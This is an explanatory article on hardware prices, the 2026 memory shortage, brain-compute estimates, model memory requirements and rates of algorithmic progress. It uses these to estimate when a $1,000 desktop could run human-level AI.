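The price of memory, however, depends heavily on how fast the AI has to read it. The eight H100s in the DeepSeek server have 640 GB of memory in total. The same amount of PC memory cost only about $1,040 in June 2025, but a typical desktop reads its memory at around 100 GB per second, while a single H100 reads at more than 3,000.

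Kurzweil was much too optimistic, even about arithmetic speed. He expected $1,000 to buy 20,000 trillion operations a second by about 2020 or 2023. At the RTX 5070's sale price, $1,000 buys less than 1% of that at 16 bits. Closing the gap would take seven or eight more doublings. At the rates in the table, excluding the one-year doubling time that nobody has measured, that would take until between 2039 and 2047.

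Hall's 2007 forecast that $1,000 would buy about 30 trillion operations a second by around 2020 was very good. In September 2020 NVIDIA launched the RTX 3080, rated at 30 trillion 32-bit operations a second, for $699. Many buyers couldn't get one at that price, partly because cryptocurrency miners were buying graphics cards. The program for human-level AI, which Hall thought was missing in 2006, was still missing in 2020.

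Comparing the RTX 3080 with the RTX 5070 weakens the case for optimism. Six years after the RTX 3080 came out, a buyer pays $840 for an RTX 5070, which has about the same 32-bit speed, 2 GB more memory and slightly less bandwidth. The newer card is much better at low-precision arithmetic, which helps AI users, but the retail price of 32-bit arithmetic has recently risen. Tom's Hardware's *GPU price tracking 2026* (2026) lists the RTX 5070's launch price as $549, at which the card did about 56 billion 32-bit operations a second per dollar. At $840 it does 37 billion, less than the best card of 2022 did at its launch price.

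The forecasts were also for a whole computer, and a graphics card is only one part of it. The table adds the prices The National gives for a 32 GB memory kit and a 1 TB drive.

| Part | 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5070 | $549 | $840 |
| 32 GB of memory | $52 | $250 |
| 1 TB solid-state drive | $100 | $392 |
| Total | $701 | $1,482 |

In 2025 a careful buyer had about $300 left for a processor, motherboard, power supply and case, which is tight but possible. In late 2026 the three parts alone cost almost $1,500. Even with the RTX 5050, the cheapest card in the same range, which cost $420 in the US in October, they would total $1,062 before the buyer had a processor. A complete desktop with an RTX 5070 Ti, the next card up, cost $2,800 at a discount, according to GamesRadar+'s *The best Black Friday deal on an RTX 5070 Ti rig* (2026).

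Even at these prices, gaming cards are better value than data-centre GPUs in some ways. Per dollar, the RTX 5070 has about three times the memory and nearly six times the bandwidth of the B300. But each RTX 5070 has only 12 GB of memory, and gaming cards lack the very fast links that would let many of them work as one.

### Why home computers became more expensive

Home computers became more expensive mainly because AI companies wanted more memory than the industry could make. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron produce roughly 90% of the world's DRAM, according to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (2026). They can use their wafers for PC memory, the graphics memory in gaming cards or the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in AI chips. When there aren't enough wafers, they give priority to the highest-paying customers, which are AI companies.

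Micron has said that a gigabyte of HBM also needs about three times as much wafer as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so each gigabyte the company makes for an AI chip displaces about three that could have gone into PCs. Engadget reports that a Samsung executive expected HBM to reach nearly 30% of DRAM production in 2027, up from 20% in 2026. If those percentages are shares of wafers, the output of other DRAM would fall by about an eighth unless manufacturers processed more wafers.

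Data centres also need flash chips for storage and ordinary memory for their servers' central processors. Altogether, AI data centres will use about 70% of the world's DRAM in 2026, according to Engadget. The National reports estimated HBM sales of $77 billion for the year, up from about $4 billion in 2023.

Memory prices rose quickly once buyers saw the shortage coming. In October 2025 OpenAI announced agreements under which Samsung and SK Hynix might supply up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month for its data centres. This was future demand and did not reduce the supply available at the time. In November Samsung raised the prices of some memory chips to as much as 60% above September's. From November to February, one popular memory kit was in stock on Amazon's US site only 11% to 21% of the time. Its price rose from $125 to $550. The National checked 18 memory and storage products and found that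 all had risen in price, by 85% to 553%.

Most of the price increase is profit. Micron's operating margin, the share of revenue left after production, research and other running costs, rose in a year from 32% to almost 81%. Its costs therefore fell from 68 cents of each dollar of sales to about 19. If the cost of each chip hadn't changed, Micron would have had to charge about 3.6 times as much to reach that margin. The price of memory in 2026 is therefore a poor guide to what memory costs to make, and competition could eventually remove much of the difference.

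Graphics cards carry their own memory, and the cards with more of it rose most in price. NVIDIA sells the RTX 5060 Ti in nearly identical versions with 8 GB and 16 GB. At launch, the 16 GB version cost about $50 more. By early September 2026 the difference was $261, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*. This is especially bad for people who want to run AI at home, because a card's memory limits which models it can hold.

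The RTX 5090 has 32 GB, more than any other gaming card NVIDIA makes, and its price rose further than any other's.

| Date | RTX 5090, US price |
|---|---|
| January 2025 (launch price) | $1,999 |
| September 2025 | $2,250 |
| July 2026 | $4,329 |
| Early September 2026 | $4,999 |
| October 2026 | $9,400 |
| 15 November 2026 | $6,599 |

The July price comes from The National and both September prices from Tom's Hardware. The October figure is TechSpot's, as reported in TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 5080 Super rumor suggests it's now delayed* (2026). That figure is only a rough guide, because TechSpot looks for the cheapest card in stock, and when hardly any shop has one, a single seller can set the price. Two weeks into November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models* listed RTX 5090s from $6,599, still more than three times the launch price.

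Prices of cheaper cards rose less, but by the autumn nearly all of them were rising. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) compared ten countries and found that graphics card prices had risen 35% in three months. They rose another 6% in November, according to 24.kg's *Видеокарты по всему миру подорожали на 44 процента*, a Kyrgyz news report on figures from the video channel Hardware Unboxed. By then most current cards cost about 50% more than their recommended prices.

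Complete PCs have risen less in price, partly because large manufacturers buy some of their parts under older contracts. The National reports that the research firm IDC expected the average price of a PC to rise by 18.3% in 2026, and sales to fall by 11.3%. Some of that price rise may come from people buying fewer cheap models, rather than from the same model costing more.

### Another memory cycle, or a lasting change?

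Memory has gone through many booms and busts. When prices are high, every manufacturer wants to build a factory. The factories take years to finish and tend to open around the same time, and the extra supply pushes prices down. Contract prices for memory chips more than doubled between 2016 and 2018, then fell by about two-thirds by the end of 2019. As recently as 2023, memory makers lost billions of dollars because they had produced too much.

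Memory makers expect the shortage to last several more years. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, told investors that supply would be "much tighter in calendar 2027 and 2028" than in 2026. SK Hynix's chairman, Chey Tae-won, said it would take at least four to five years to build enough capacity, and that production would fall about 20% short of demand until at least 2030. The consultancy Bain calls the change "structural, not cyclical".

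Memory makers benefit when customers expect years of shortage, because those customers will sign long contracts at high prices. Many have done so. Engadget reports that Samsung had sold almost 80% of its 2027 memory output, with roughly 70% under five-year contracts, and that Micron had sold 75% of its HBM for 2027 at prices well above those of 2026. These contracts are better evidence of a long shortage than the executives' statements, but they don't rule out a bust, since customers can run short of money and ask for new terms.

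Some people expect prices to ease sooner. Jason Chen, the chief executive of the PC maker Acer, thought they could level off in 2027 if cheap Chinese memory reached the market. In October 2026, memory companies' shares fell after a South Korean newspaper quoted experts who expected a large increase in supply in 2029. Huang dismissed the idea of a surplus, saying "you can always use more" memory. But NVIDIA buys a huge amount of memory, so he has a strong reason to want its makers to keep building factories.

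The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Deloitte, another consultancy, estimates that new factories may not add much capacity until 2029 or 2030, which is about when pessimistic investors expect a glut. Prices will most likely stay high for a few more years and then fall, because profit margins of 80% give every memory maker, including the Chinese ones, a strong reason to expand. How far prices fall will depend on whether AI companies' demand is still growing when the factories open, which nobody can know yet.

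If the price of ordinary memory returned to its post-2010 trend by the end of 2029, the 32 GB kit would cost about $25, and $1,000 would buy nearly 1,300 GB. It would buy only 128 GB if the kit still cost $250.

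## How large a machine human-level AI would need

When a $1,000 desktop could run human-level AI depends on how much arithmetic and memory the AI would need. Researchers have estimated these amounts from the human brain and from existing AI models. The brain suggests how much arithmetic would be enough with the right program. Existing models show how much memory and bandwidth a working system uses, but nobody knows how much larger or smaller a human-level system would be.

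### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec started with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, describes the optic nerve as a cable of a million fibres, each reporting edges or movement in one small patch of the image. The retina handles about ten such images a second, and a vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina therefore takes

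1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 1 billion instructions per second

or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec multiplied by 100,000 and got 100 million MIPS. Counting each instruction as one arithmetic operation makes that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Grace used a formula fitted to real computers instead and got about 3 × 10¹³.

The weakest step in Moravec's estimate is the last one, where he scales up from the retina to the whole brain by volume. By his own figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain has 100 billion, 1,000 times as many. Scaling by the number of neurons would have given 1 million MIPS, a hundredth of his estimate. The rest of the brain may also work quite differently from the retina.

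Moravec's estimate allows each neuron 1,000 instructions a second. He admitted that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can send 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. He assumed a very efficient program that does the job of about a thousand neurons at once, without imitating any of them individually.

### How much of the brain to imitate

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book, Kurzweil estimated that reproducing what each region of the brain does, using shortcuts like Moravec's, would take 10¹⁶ calculations a second. He estimated that simulating every connection would take 10¹⁹, a thousand times more, by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 1,000 calculations per signal.

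In their 2008 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom also estimated the memory for each level of detail.

| What the computer imitates | FLOP/s | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 TB |
| Individual neurons and their pulses | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 TB |
| Electrical activity inside each neuron | 10²² | 10,000 TB |
| Chemicals inside each neuron | 10²⁵ | 1,000,000 TB |

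The third row, for example, divides the brain's neurons into 10¹⁵ compartments and updates each one 10,000 times a second, with 1,000 operations per update. (The inputs for the second row multiply to 10¹⁹, ten times the figure in the report.) According to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop thought the last three levels were the most plausible. Nobody has tested which level is enough, since nobody has yet emulated a human brain. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* counts fewer than 500 people worldwide working on brain emulation.

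*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is a broader study, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. He put the most trust in estimating how much computing it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in just enough detail to match its performance. He found estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible. He gave less weight to Moravec's method of scaling up from one part of the brain. For an upper limit, he compared the brain's energy use with the least energy that physics allows for erasing a bit of information.

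Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He warned that his background was in philosophy rather than neuroscience, and that the experts he interviewed may have leaned towards low estimates.

AI Impacts found published estimates ranging from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s. They vary this much mainly because researchers were answering different questions. Sandberg and Bostrom wanted to copy a particular brain, so they had to include any detail that might affect how it behaves. Moravec wanted a machine that could do the same work as a brain by any method. A desktop computer would only need to do the work, so the lower estimates are more relevant here, although the higher ones could still matter if nobody finds a method that needs less computing power than copying a brain.

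The estimate also depends on what is compared. The researcher K. Eric Drexler compared specific AI programs with the parts of the brain that do similar tasks, and concluded that the whole brain's basic capacity is below 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. AI Impacts compared how fast brains and supercomputers pass messages through a network. If brains have the same ratio of messages to arithmetic as supercomputers, their capacity is about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

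Hardware can also increase the amount of computation required. One participant in an online debate pointed out that a graphics card reaches its top speed only when it multiplies full grids of numbers. Each neuron connects to a tiny fraction of the others, so most entries in a grid of the brain's connections would be zeros, and the card would waste most of its work. They estimated that a brain model that needs about 10¹⁴ useful operations a second could need 10¹⁷ on such a card.

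The table shows how much the hardware for some of these estimates would cost using H100s, at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and $25,000 each. The last column gives the number of years until equally fast hardware costs $1,000, if price-performance doubles every 1.7 to 2.5 years.

| Estimate | FLOP/s | H100s | Price | Years to $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, "more likely than not" enough | 10¹⁵ | 1 | $25,000 | 8–12 |
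| Kurzweil, brain regions | 10¹⁶ | 10 | $250,000 | 14–20 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, individual neurons | 10¹⁸ | 1,000 | $25 million | 25–37 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical activity | 10²² | 10 million | $250 billion | 47–70 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, chemicals | 10²⁵ | 10 billion | $250 trillion | 64–95 |

Moravec's estimate is missing because a single RTX 5070 already roughly meets it. The card still can't run human-level AI because no one has a program that would make it do a person's work. AI Impacts points out that a program less efficient than the brain would need a bigger machine, while a more efficient one could use a smaller machine. Brain estimates are therefore a better guide to what would be enough than to the minimum. They don't rule out a human-level AI that uses far less arithmetic than a brain, and matching the brain's arithmetic doesn't guarantee human-level AI.

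### Why the estimates say little about memory

Carlsmith deliberately left memory out because his colleague Ajeya Cotra needed estimates in FLOP/s to forecast how much computing it would take to train advanced AI. He assumed that the machine had enough memory, and could read it fast enough, to keep its arithmetic circuits busy, though he knew this was a big assumption. One of his examples is a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich. Storing the strength of every connection would have taken 10,000 TB, more than Izhikevich had, so his program had to work out the brain's wiring again at every time step.

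Moravec did estimate memory, but he expected the market to supply it. A computer with one megabyte per MIPS takes about a second to run through its whole memory, which he thought suited machines that deal with people. He expected buyers to keep computers near that ratio by spending their next dollar on whichever was scarcer, speed or memory. He noted that audio and video processors were an exception, with a lot of speed for very little memory. Today's AI chips descend from graphics processors, which similarly have a lot of speed for their memory.

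Sandberg and Bostrom thought processing would be a more serious problem than memory. They expected memory per dollar to grow tenfold every 4.8 years, so that by 2019 $1 million would buy the 8,000 TB needed to model individual neurons. Even at the low memory prices of June 2025, $1 million bought less than a tenth of that.

A shortage of memory is also harder to work around than a shortage of speed. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* discusses simulated minds that run at different speeds. A mind that runs half as fast needs about half the computing power, but it still needs the same memory to store what it knows. An owner willing to wait can therefore save money by buying a slower processor, but not by buying less memory.

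### A trillion-parameter model at home

Existing AI models give a more direct idea of the memory a desktop would need. Mistral Large 4 is a useful example because its size is public. The French company Mistral AI published its parameters on 29 October 2026, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. It is a mixture-of-experts model with about 1.05 trillion parameters. For each token it uses four of its 128 experts, or groups of parameters, and one that all tokens share. Together with the rest of the network, that comes to about 52 billion parameters. (Reports on the October preview gave 49 billion.)

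At exactly 4 bits per parameter, the model would take up 525 GB, and the processor would read 26 GB for each token. A desktop that reads its memory at 90 GB per second could generate at most 3.5 tokens per second, about as fast as a person speaks. At the 32 GB kit's price per gigabyte, the memory alone would have cost about $850 in June 2025 and $4,100 in September 2026.

The real 4-bit file is larger, at about 610 GB, according to Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026). That raises the memory cost to about $1,000 at the 2025 price and $4,800 at the 2026 price. Other 4-bit models are also larger than the simple rule suggests. NVIDIA reports that its 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra takes 352 GB in the same 4-bit format, rather than 275 GB. NVIDIA's engineers used 8 or 16 bits for the parts that rounding damages most, and the format also stores a scaling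 factor for each small block of parameters.

Several of those more precise parts are used for every token, while most experts are not. If Mistral made similar choices, a desktop would have to read well over 26 GB per token and generate fewer than 3.5 tokens a second.

The calculation also leaves out the rest of the computer. Most desktop motherboards can't hold 610 GB of memory. Workstation boards can, and they read it several times faster, but the board and a suitable processor can cost thousands of dollars.

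It also doesn't include the time the computer takes to read a prompt. Large 4 needs about 104 billion operations for each token it reads, so a 100,000-token document takes about 10¹⁶ operations. A desktop processor that does a trillion operations a second would need almost three hours. A gaming card could do the arithmetic in a few minutes, but it couldn't hold the model, and moving the parameters to the card piece by piece would take extra time.

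Spider's Web reports that a team at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, ran Large 4 on a single expensive Apple desktop with an M3 Ultra chip and 512 GB of memory. The model produced about 15 tokens a second, which is a comfortable speed. The 610 GB file doesn't fit in that memory, so the team almost certainly used a more heavily compressed version.

Lautier, in *Mistral Large 4*, lists compressed versions of 302 to 378 GB at about 2 bits per parameter, and one of 233 GB at about 1 bit, but notes that nobody has published a measurement of how much ability the model loses. Apple's chip reads 819 GB per second from memory, which limits the 2-bit versions to roughly 50 tokens a second. The team reached less than a third of that speed. The computer cost about $9,500 when Apple launched it in 2025.

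To write 50 tokens a second for one user, Large 4 needs about 5 trillion operations a second, a twentieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. At six tokens a second, it needs about 600,000 million operations a second and 610,000 megabytes of memory. That is almost exactly the ratio in the computers Moravec had in mind, one megabyte per million instructions per second (MIPS). An RTX 5070 has far more arithmetic speed than the model needs for one user, but only a fiftieth of the memory.

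### One server instead of a training cluster

Large 4 also weakens the sceptics' argument from the size of today's clusters, because it takes far fewer GPUs to run than it took to train. Gerke reports in *Large 4* that Mistral trained the model on 3,800 NVIDIA GPUs. According to Lautier, the company asks for only four B200s or B300s to run the 4-bit version. News.at reports that the examples on Mistral's information page use eight GPUs, which is still only about 1/475 of the number in the training cluster.

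The previous model was similar. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* describes a 675-billion-parameter model that the company trained on 3,000 H200 GPUs. At 4 bits per parameter, it runs on a single server of H100 GPUs, which usually has eight.

Training clusters are so large mainly because developers want to finish quickly. If training takes about four times the memory of the 16-bit parameters, Mistral's Large 4 would need about 8,400 GB. Thirty-two B300s hold that much, although in practice training would also need memory for intermediate results. Mistral needed most of the 3,800 GPUs only to process the training text in weeks or months instead of many years.

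In the formula for the price of a cluster, N × (p + s + b), the number of chips the buyer needs, N, is therefore 4 or 8 rather than 3,800. Four B300s cost about $220,000, while 3,800 would cost about $209 million. The price would have to halve about ten more times to reach $1,000 from $209 million than from $220,000. At the pace at which the price of arithmetic falls, those ten halvings would take 17 to 25 years.

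The sceptics still have a good argument, because $220,000 is 220 times the price of the desktop and doesn't include the rest of the server. But Large 4 needs only one server, so the obstacle is the price of that server, not the cost of a cluster's network, building or substation.

A much larger model could need part of the network again. A rack of 72 GPUs in NVIDIA's GB200 generation has about 13,000 GB of fast memory, enough for a 4-bit model about twenty times the size of Large 4. Bernstein estimates that the rack's computing hardware costs $3.4 million. That price would have to halve nearly twelve times to reach $1,000, which would take 20 to 29 years if it fell as fast as the price of arithmetic. One copy of a human-level AI would need a machine that fills a building only if the model were much too large for such a rack.

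### Long reasoning and many attempts

Human-level work may take far more tokens than the answer itself. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and agents (models that use tools and carry out tasks over many steps) also write plans, commands and corrections. At 3.5 tokens a second, an answer that takes 10,000 tokens of reasoning arrives after about 48 minutes. The extra tokens hardly change the memory requirement, but the owner needs more bandwidth to get the answer in a reasonable time.

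Developers can also have a model try the same problem many times and choose the most common or most promising answer. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on 100 visual puzzles of a kind people usually find easy. It solved 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024, but the tokens generated per puzzle rose from about 330,000 to about 57 million. A desktop generating 3.5 tokens a second would need a little over a day per puzzle for six attempts and about six months for 1,024.

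That comparison somewhat understates what the desktop could do. With enough working memory, it could run many attempts at once and use each reading of the parameters for all of them. Agents that use the same model could likewise share one copy of the parameters, though each would need its own working memory. Parallel work therefore doesn't make a desktop-sized AI need a cluster, unless the owner also needs the results quickly.

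The cost of results like o3's also fell quickly. The foundation estimated that o3's 1,024 attempts cost about $4,500 per puzzle. A year later it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved 90.5% at about $12 per puzzle. The first system to do human-level work may likewise use far more computing than later ones need.

Models with similar scores can use quite different numbers of tokens. In figures from 2026, Large 4 scored 48% on an index of coding tasks from the research firm Artificial Analysis, and GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 49%. Lautier reports that Large 4 used 47% fewer tokens per task on average. Spider's Web attributes the comparison to Mistral, which makes Large 4 and so has an obvious interest in the result. Even if the comparison is accurate, the number of tokens only partly determines how much computation a task needs, because a larger model does more work for each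 token.

### Remembering and learning on the job

An AI that works on a project for months, as a person might, has to keep track of what happened earlier. Large 4 can take in up to 1 million tokens at once, but the real limit depends on the machine, according to Spider's Web. Even for the 8-billion-parameter model described earlier, 1 million tokens would add about 120 GB of intermediate results. The model would have to read those results for each new token, which alone takes 1.3 seconds at 90 GB per second. Newer designs store or read less per token. An AI can also keep written notes instead of the full record, though the notes may leave out something it later needs.

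An AI that learns on the job could need much more memory. Adjusting all of Large 4's parameters in the usual way would take 8,400 GB, the same as training it and about 14 times the size of the 4-bit file. Training a small set of extra parameters instead would take far less memory, but it isn't clear that this would let an AI improve over the years as an employee does.

A developer could also extend Moravec's idea of training robots at the factory and copying the results, by collecting experience from many users, retraining the model on a cluster and sending everyone the new version. This would work well for general skills, such as using a new programming language, but less well for learning about one company's customers and habits, which the company may not want to share.

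### The size of the leading models

These examples don't show how large a human-level AI would be, because the strongest models are not open. Gerke writes that models from OpenAI and Anthropic are ahead of Large 4 in software development. Neither company publishes how many parameters its leading models have or how many chips it uses to answer one person. The price per token is weak evidence of either, since it also depends on the company's profit and on how many people share each machine.

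If the first human-level AI has ten times as many parameters as Large 4, the price of the hardware needed to run it would have to halve about 3.3 more times to reach $1,000. That would add six to eight years if the hardware gets cheaper as fast as arithmetic does, but about 27 years if it gets cheaper only as fast as memory in data-centre GPUs.

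## How far better software shrinks the machine

Developers keep finding ways to do the same work with a smaller model. GPT-3, released in 2020, needed 22 times as much memory as gpt-oss-20b, a more capable model released in 2025. At the rate ordinary memory has been getting cheaper since 2010, its price would have fallen only 2.3-fold over the same period. If the memory needed for human-level AI shrinks as quickly, desktop buyers won't have to wait for memory to get cheaper.

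### How a smaller model catches up

A developer can improve a small model by training it for longer. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the same amount of computation can train a large model on few tokens or a small one on many. OpenAI trained GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens. The same computation would train gpt-oss-20b, which uses 3.6 billion parameters per token, on about 15 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that the two models took about the same computation to train, and that gpt-oss-20b scores far higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Each extra trillion tokens helps a small model less than the last, but the developer pays for the extra training once, and every user gets a model that is cheaper to run.

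Developers have also improved the training text by filtering out poor web pages and adding synthetic text, which other models write to teach particular skills. According to Epoch AI's post, better data accounts for most recent progress in AI software. Such data helps most on the tasks it targets, so a small model can look stronger in tests than it is in ordinary use.

Distillation means training a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of Google's BERT with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training computation. The 3% excludes the computation Google used to train BERT, and DistilBERT could not have been made without BERT.

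Distillation may pass on reasoning better than knowledge. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained a 33-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series on the output of DeepSeek-R1. In scores Epoch AI collected, the retrained model correctly answered 62% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems, compared with 47% for Alibaba's own version. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that covers many subjects, the score rose only from 70% to 74%.

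Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts memory to a quarter, usually with a small loss of quality. Epoch AI warns that going much below 4 bits tends to damage the output. There is also little left to gain, because even one bit per parameter would save only another factor of four. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites estimates that a parameter can hold about 2 to 3.6 bits of knowledge. If a model held 3.6 bits in each parameter, rounding its parameters to 2 bits would erase some of that knowledge.

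Sparse designs, such as mixture-of-experts models, save bandwidth and arithmetic but not memory. Epoch AI notes that they do better than dense models (which use every parameter for every token) with the same number of active parameters, but worse than dense models with the same total. They are therefore a poor fit for a 12 GB graphics card and much better suited to a desktop with a lot of cheap, slow memory.

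### How far behind a home graphics card is

In August 2025 Epoch AI measured how long models that fit on one consumer graphics card take to match the best models of any size. To decide which models fit, it estimated that a parameter stored at 4 bits takes about 0.54 bytes, including some overhead, and added about 7 GB for a conversation of 8,000 tokens and 2 GB for other software. By this estimate, an RTX 4090, with 24 GB of memory, can hold a model of about 27 billion parameters, and an RTX 5090, with 32 GB, can hold one of about 40 billion. Epoch AI set the limit at 28 billion parameters for the period before the RTX 5090 came out and 40 billion afterwards.

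They then took the highest-scoring open models within those limits and fitted a trend line to their scores over time. They fitted another line to the best models of any size, and measured the average distance between the two.

| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 7.3 months |
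| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | An average of several benchmarks, including the two above | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena | Which of two answers users prefer | 12.4 months |

Epoch AI summarised the lag as 6 to 12 months. It warned that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks. The result for LM Arena, where users ask their own questions, also suggests a longer lag.

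Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium shows how much the choice of test can matter. It has 14 billion parameters, while Epoch AI's table gives 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. In April 2024 Phi-3 Medium scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, slightly above the 31% scored by the June 2023 version of GPT-4. But it was 74 points behind on LM Arena, so users would prefer GPT-4's answer about 60% of the time. Small models have been catching up on LM Arena too, gaining 125 points a year while the best models gained 80.

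The study's result is for the RTX 5090, which is well over the budget for a $1,000 desktop. Epoch AI gave its price as under $2,500, and by November 2026 it cost more than $6,000. A 12 GB card such as the RTX 5070 is a fairer test, though even that no longer fits into a complete $1,000 computer. Software takes up 2 GB of the card's memory and a conversation with a small model takes up another 1 to 2 GB, which leaves room for about 15 billion parameters.

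Models of that size did surprisingly well on the exams in Epoch AI's data. Alibaba's Qwen3 14B, from April 2025, matched or beat OpenAI's o1-mini, released seven months earlier, on GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and the Artificial Analysis index. Small models did much worse on LM Arena, where users vote on answers. The highest score for a model of that size was 1,258, for Microsoft's Phi-4 of December 2024, below the 1,275 of a GPT-4 version released 18 months earlier. The cheaper card was therefore about seven months behind on exams and more than a year and a half behind in user votes.

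Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) repeated the finding that December, but Epoch does not seem to have measured the lag again in 2026. More recent evidence is less systematic. One example is *The Desktop Frontier*, a talk by Osman (2026), who heads a company that helps people run AI on their own hardware. Osman said that Qwen 3.6-27B beat a 397-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had released two or three months before. Notes published with the talk confirm some gains in coding, but report that the larger model still wins several comparisons of knowledge and reasoning.

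Osman also predicted that by late 2027 a single RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model with 744 billion parameters. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GLM-5.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 about 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 came out. If Osman is right, a home card would reach GPT-5.4's level almost two years after that model's release, a much longer lag than Epoch AI measured. He called his estimate conservative, so the lag may be shorter.

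### How fast the requirement falls

Most studies of AI software estimate how much less computation it takes each year to train a model of a given ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first combined 38 benchmarks into a single ability score for each of 179 models. They then assumed that

C = k × log F + b

where C is a model's ability, F the number of operations used to train it, k the benefit of extra computation and b the quality of the algorithms and data. Meta trained each generation of its Llama models with the same methods at several sizes, so the differences within a generation give k, which averaged 0.168. The researchers found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the best models. To keep C the same, log F can then fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168 each year, so the computation falls by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

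This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on k. Using Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold fall each year, and using Llama 3.1 alone gives a twentyfold fall. The researchers' full range runs from no improvement to a factor of 50.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used a simpler method. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis index, it found the least computation anyone had used to train a model that good, and measured how quickly that minimum fell. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

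The factor was about 30,000 at one level and only 2 at another, which suggests that a few unusual models had a large influence. A reader objected that the result depended on two wasteful models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. The author removed both and still got a weighted average of 44. The reader withdrew that objection but still thought the method overstated progress, partly because developers tune newer models more heavily to benchmarks. The author's overall estimate is 20, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

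The two studies' results differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues wanted to relate a model's ability to the computation in its own final training run, so they excluded distilled models, which also benefit from the computation used to train the larger models they learn from. MIRI measured how quickly others catch up once a capability exists, and those others can use the first model to teach their own. MIRI's measure is closer to the desktop case, since a human-level AI on a cluster could help train a smaller successor.

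Some improvements also work better in large training runs. Epoch AI's post describes an experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10¹⁵ operations of training and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶. Some of the apparent improvement in software may therefore come from larger training runs. The post's author, who worked on several of the published estimates, guesses that the true rate of improvement is about tenfold a year, and thinks anything from twofold to fiftyfold is plausible.

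A model that takes less computation to train can still cost more to run. MIRI's full post compares Qwen2.5-72B with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which came out 7.5 months later, took about a tenth of the computation to train and is more capable. The newer model costs about the same per token but writes many more tokens per answer, so each answer costs more. The post also cites a study by Gundlach and colleagues of the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they found that open models became about three times as efficient each year.

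The number of parameters matters more to a desktop owner than either training computation or price. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) defines a model's "capability density" as

density = parameters a reference model would need to perform as well ÷ parameters the model actually has

A 10-billion-parameter model that performs like a 20-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. Among open models released since 2023, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. According to the notes to Osman's talk, a later version of the study, with 51 models and five benchmarks, gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls by a factor of about eleven each year.

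The table shows how long a trillion-parameter model would take to shrink to the 15 billion parameters that fit on a 12 GB card. For the two estimates of training computation, the calculation assumes that developers cut parameters and training text by the same factor, so a sixfold fall in computation makes the model only about 2.4 times smaller.

| Assumption | Parameters fall each year by a factor of | Time needed |
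|---|---|---|
| *Densing Law of LLMs*, later version | 11 | 1.8 years |
| MIRI, author's overall estimate | 4.5 | 2.8 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, if the whole gain comes from smaller models | 3 | 3.8 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.4 | 4.7 years |

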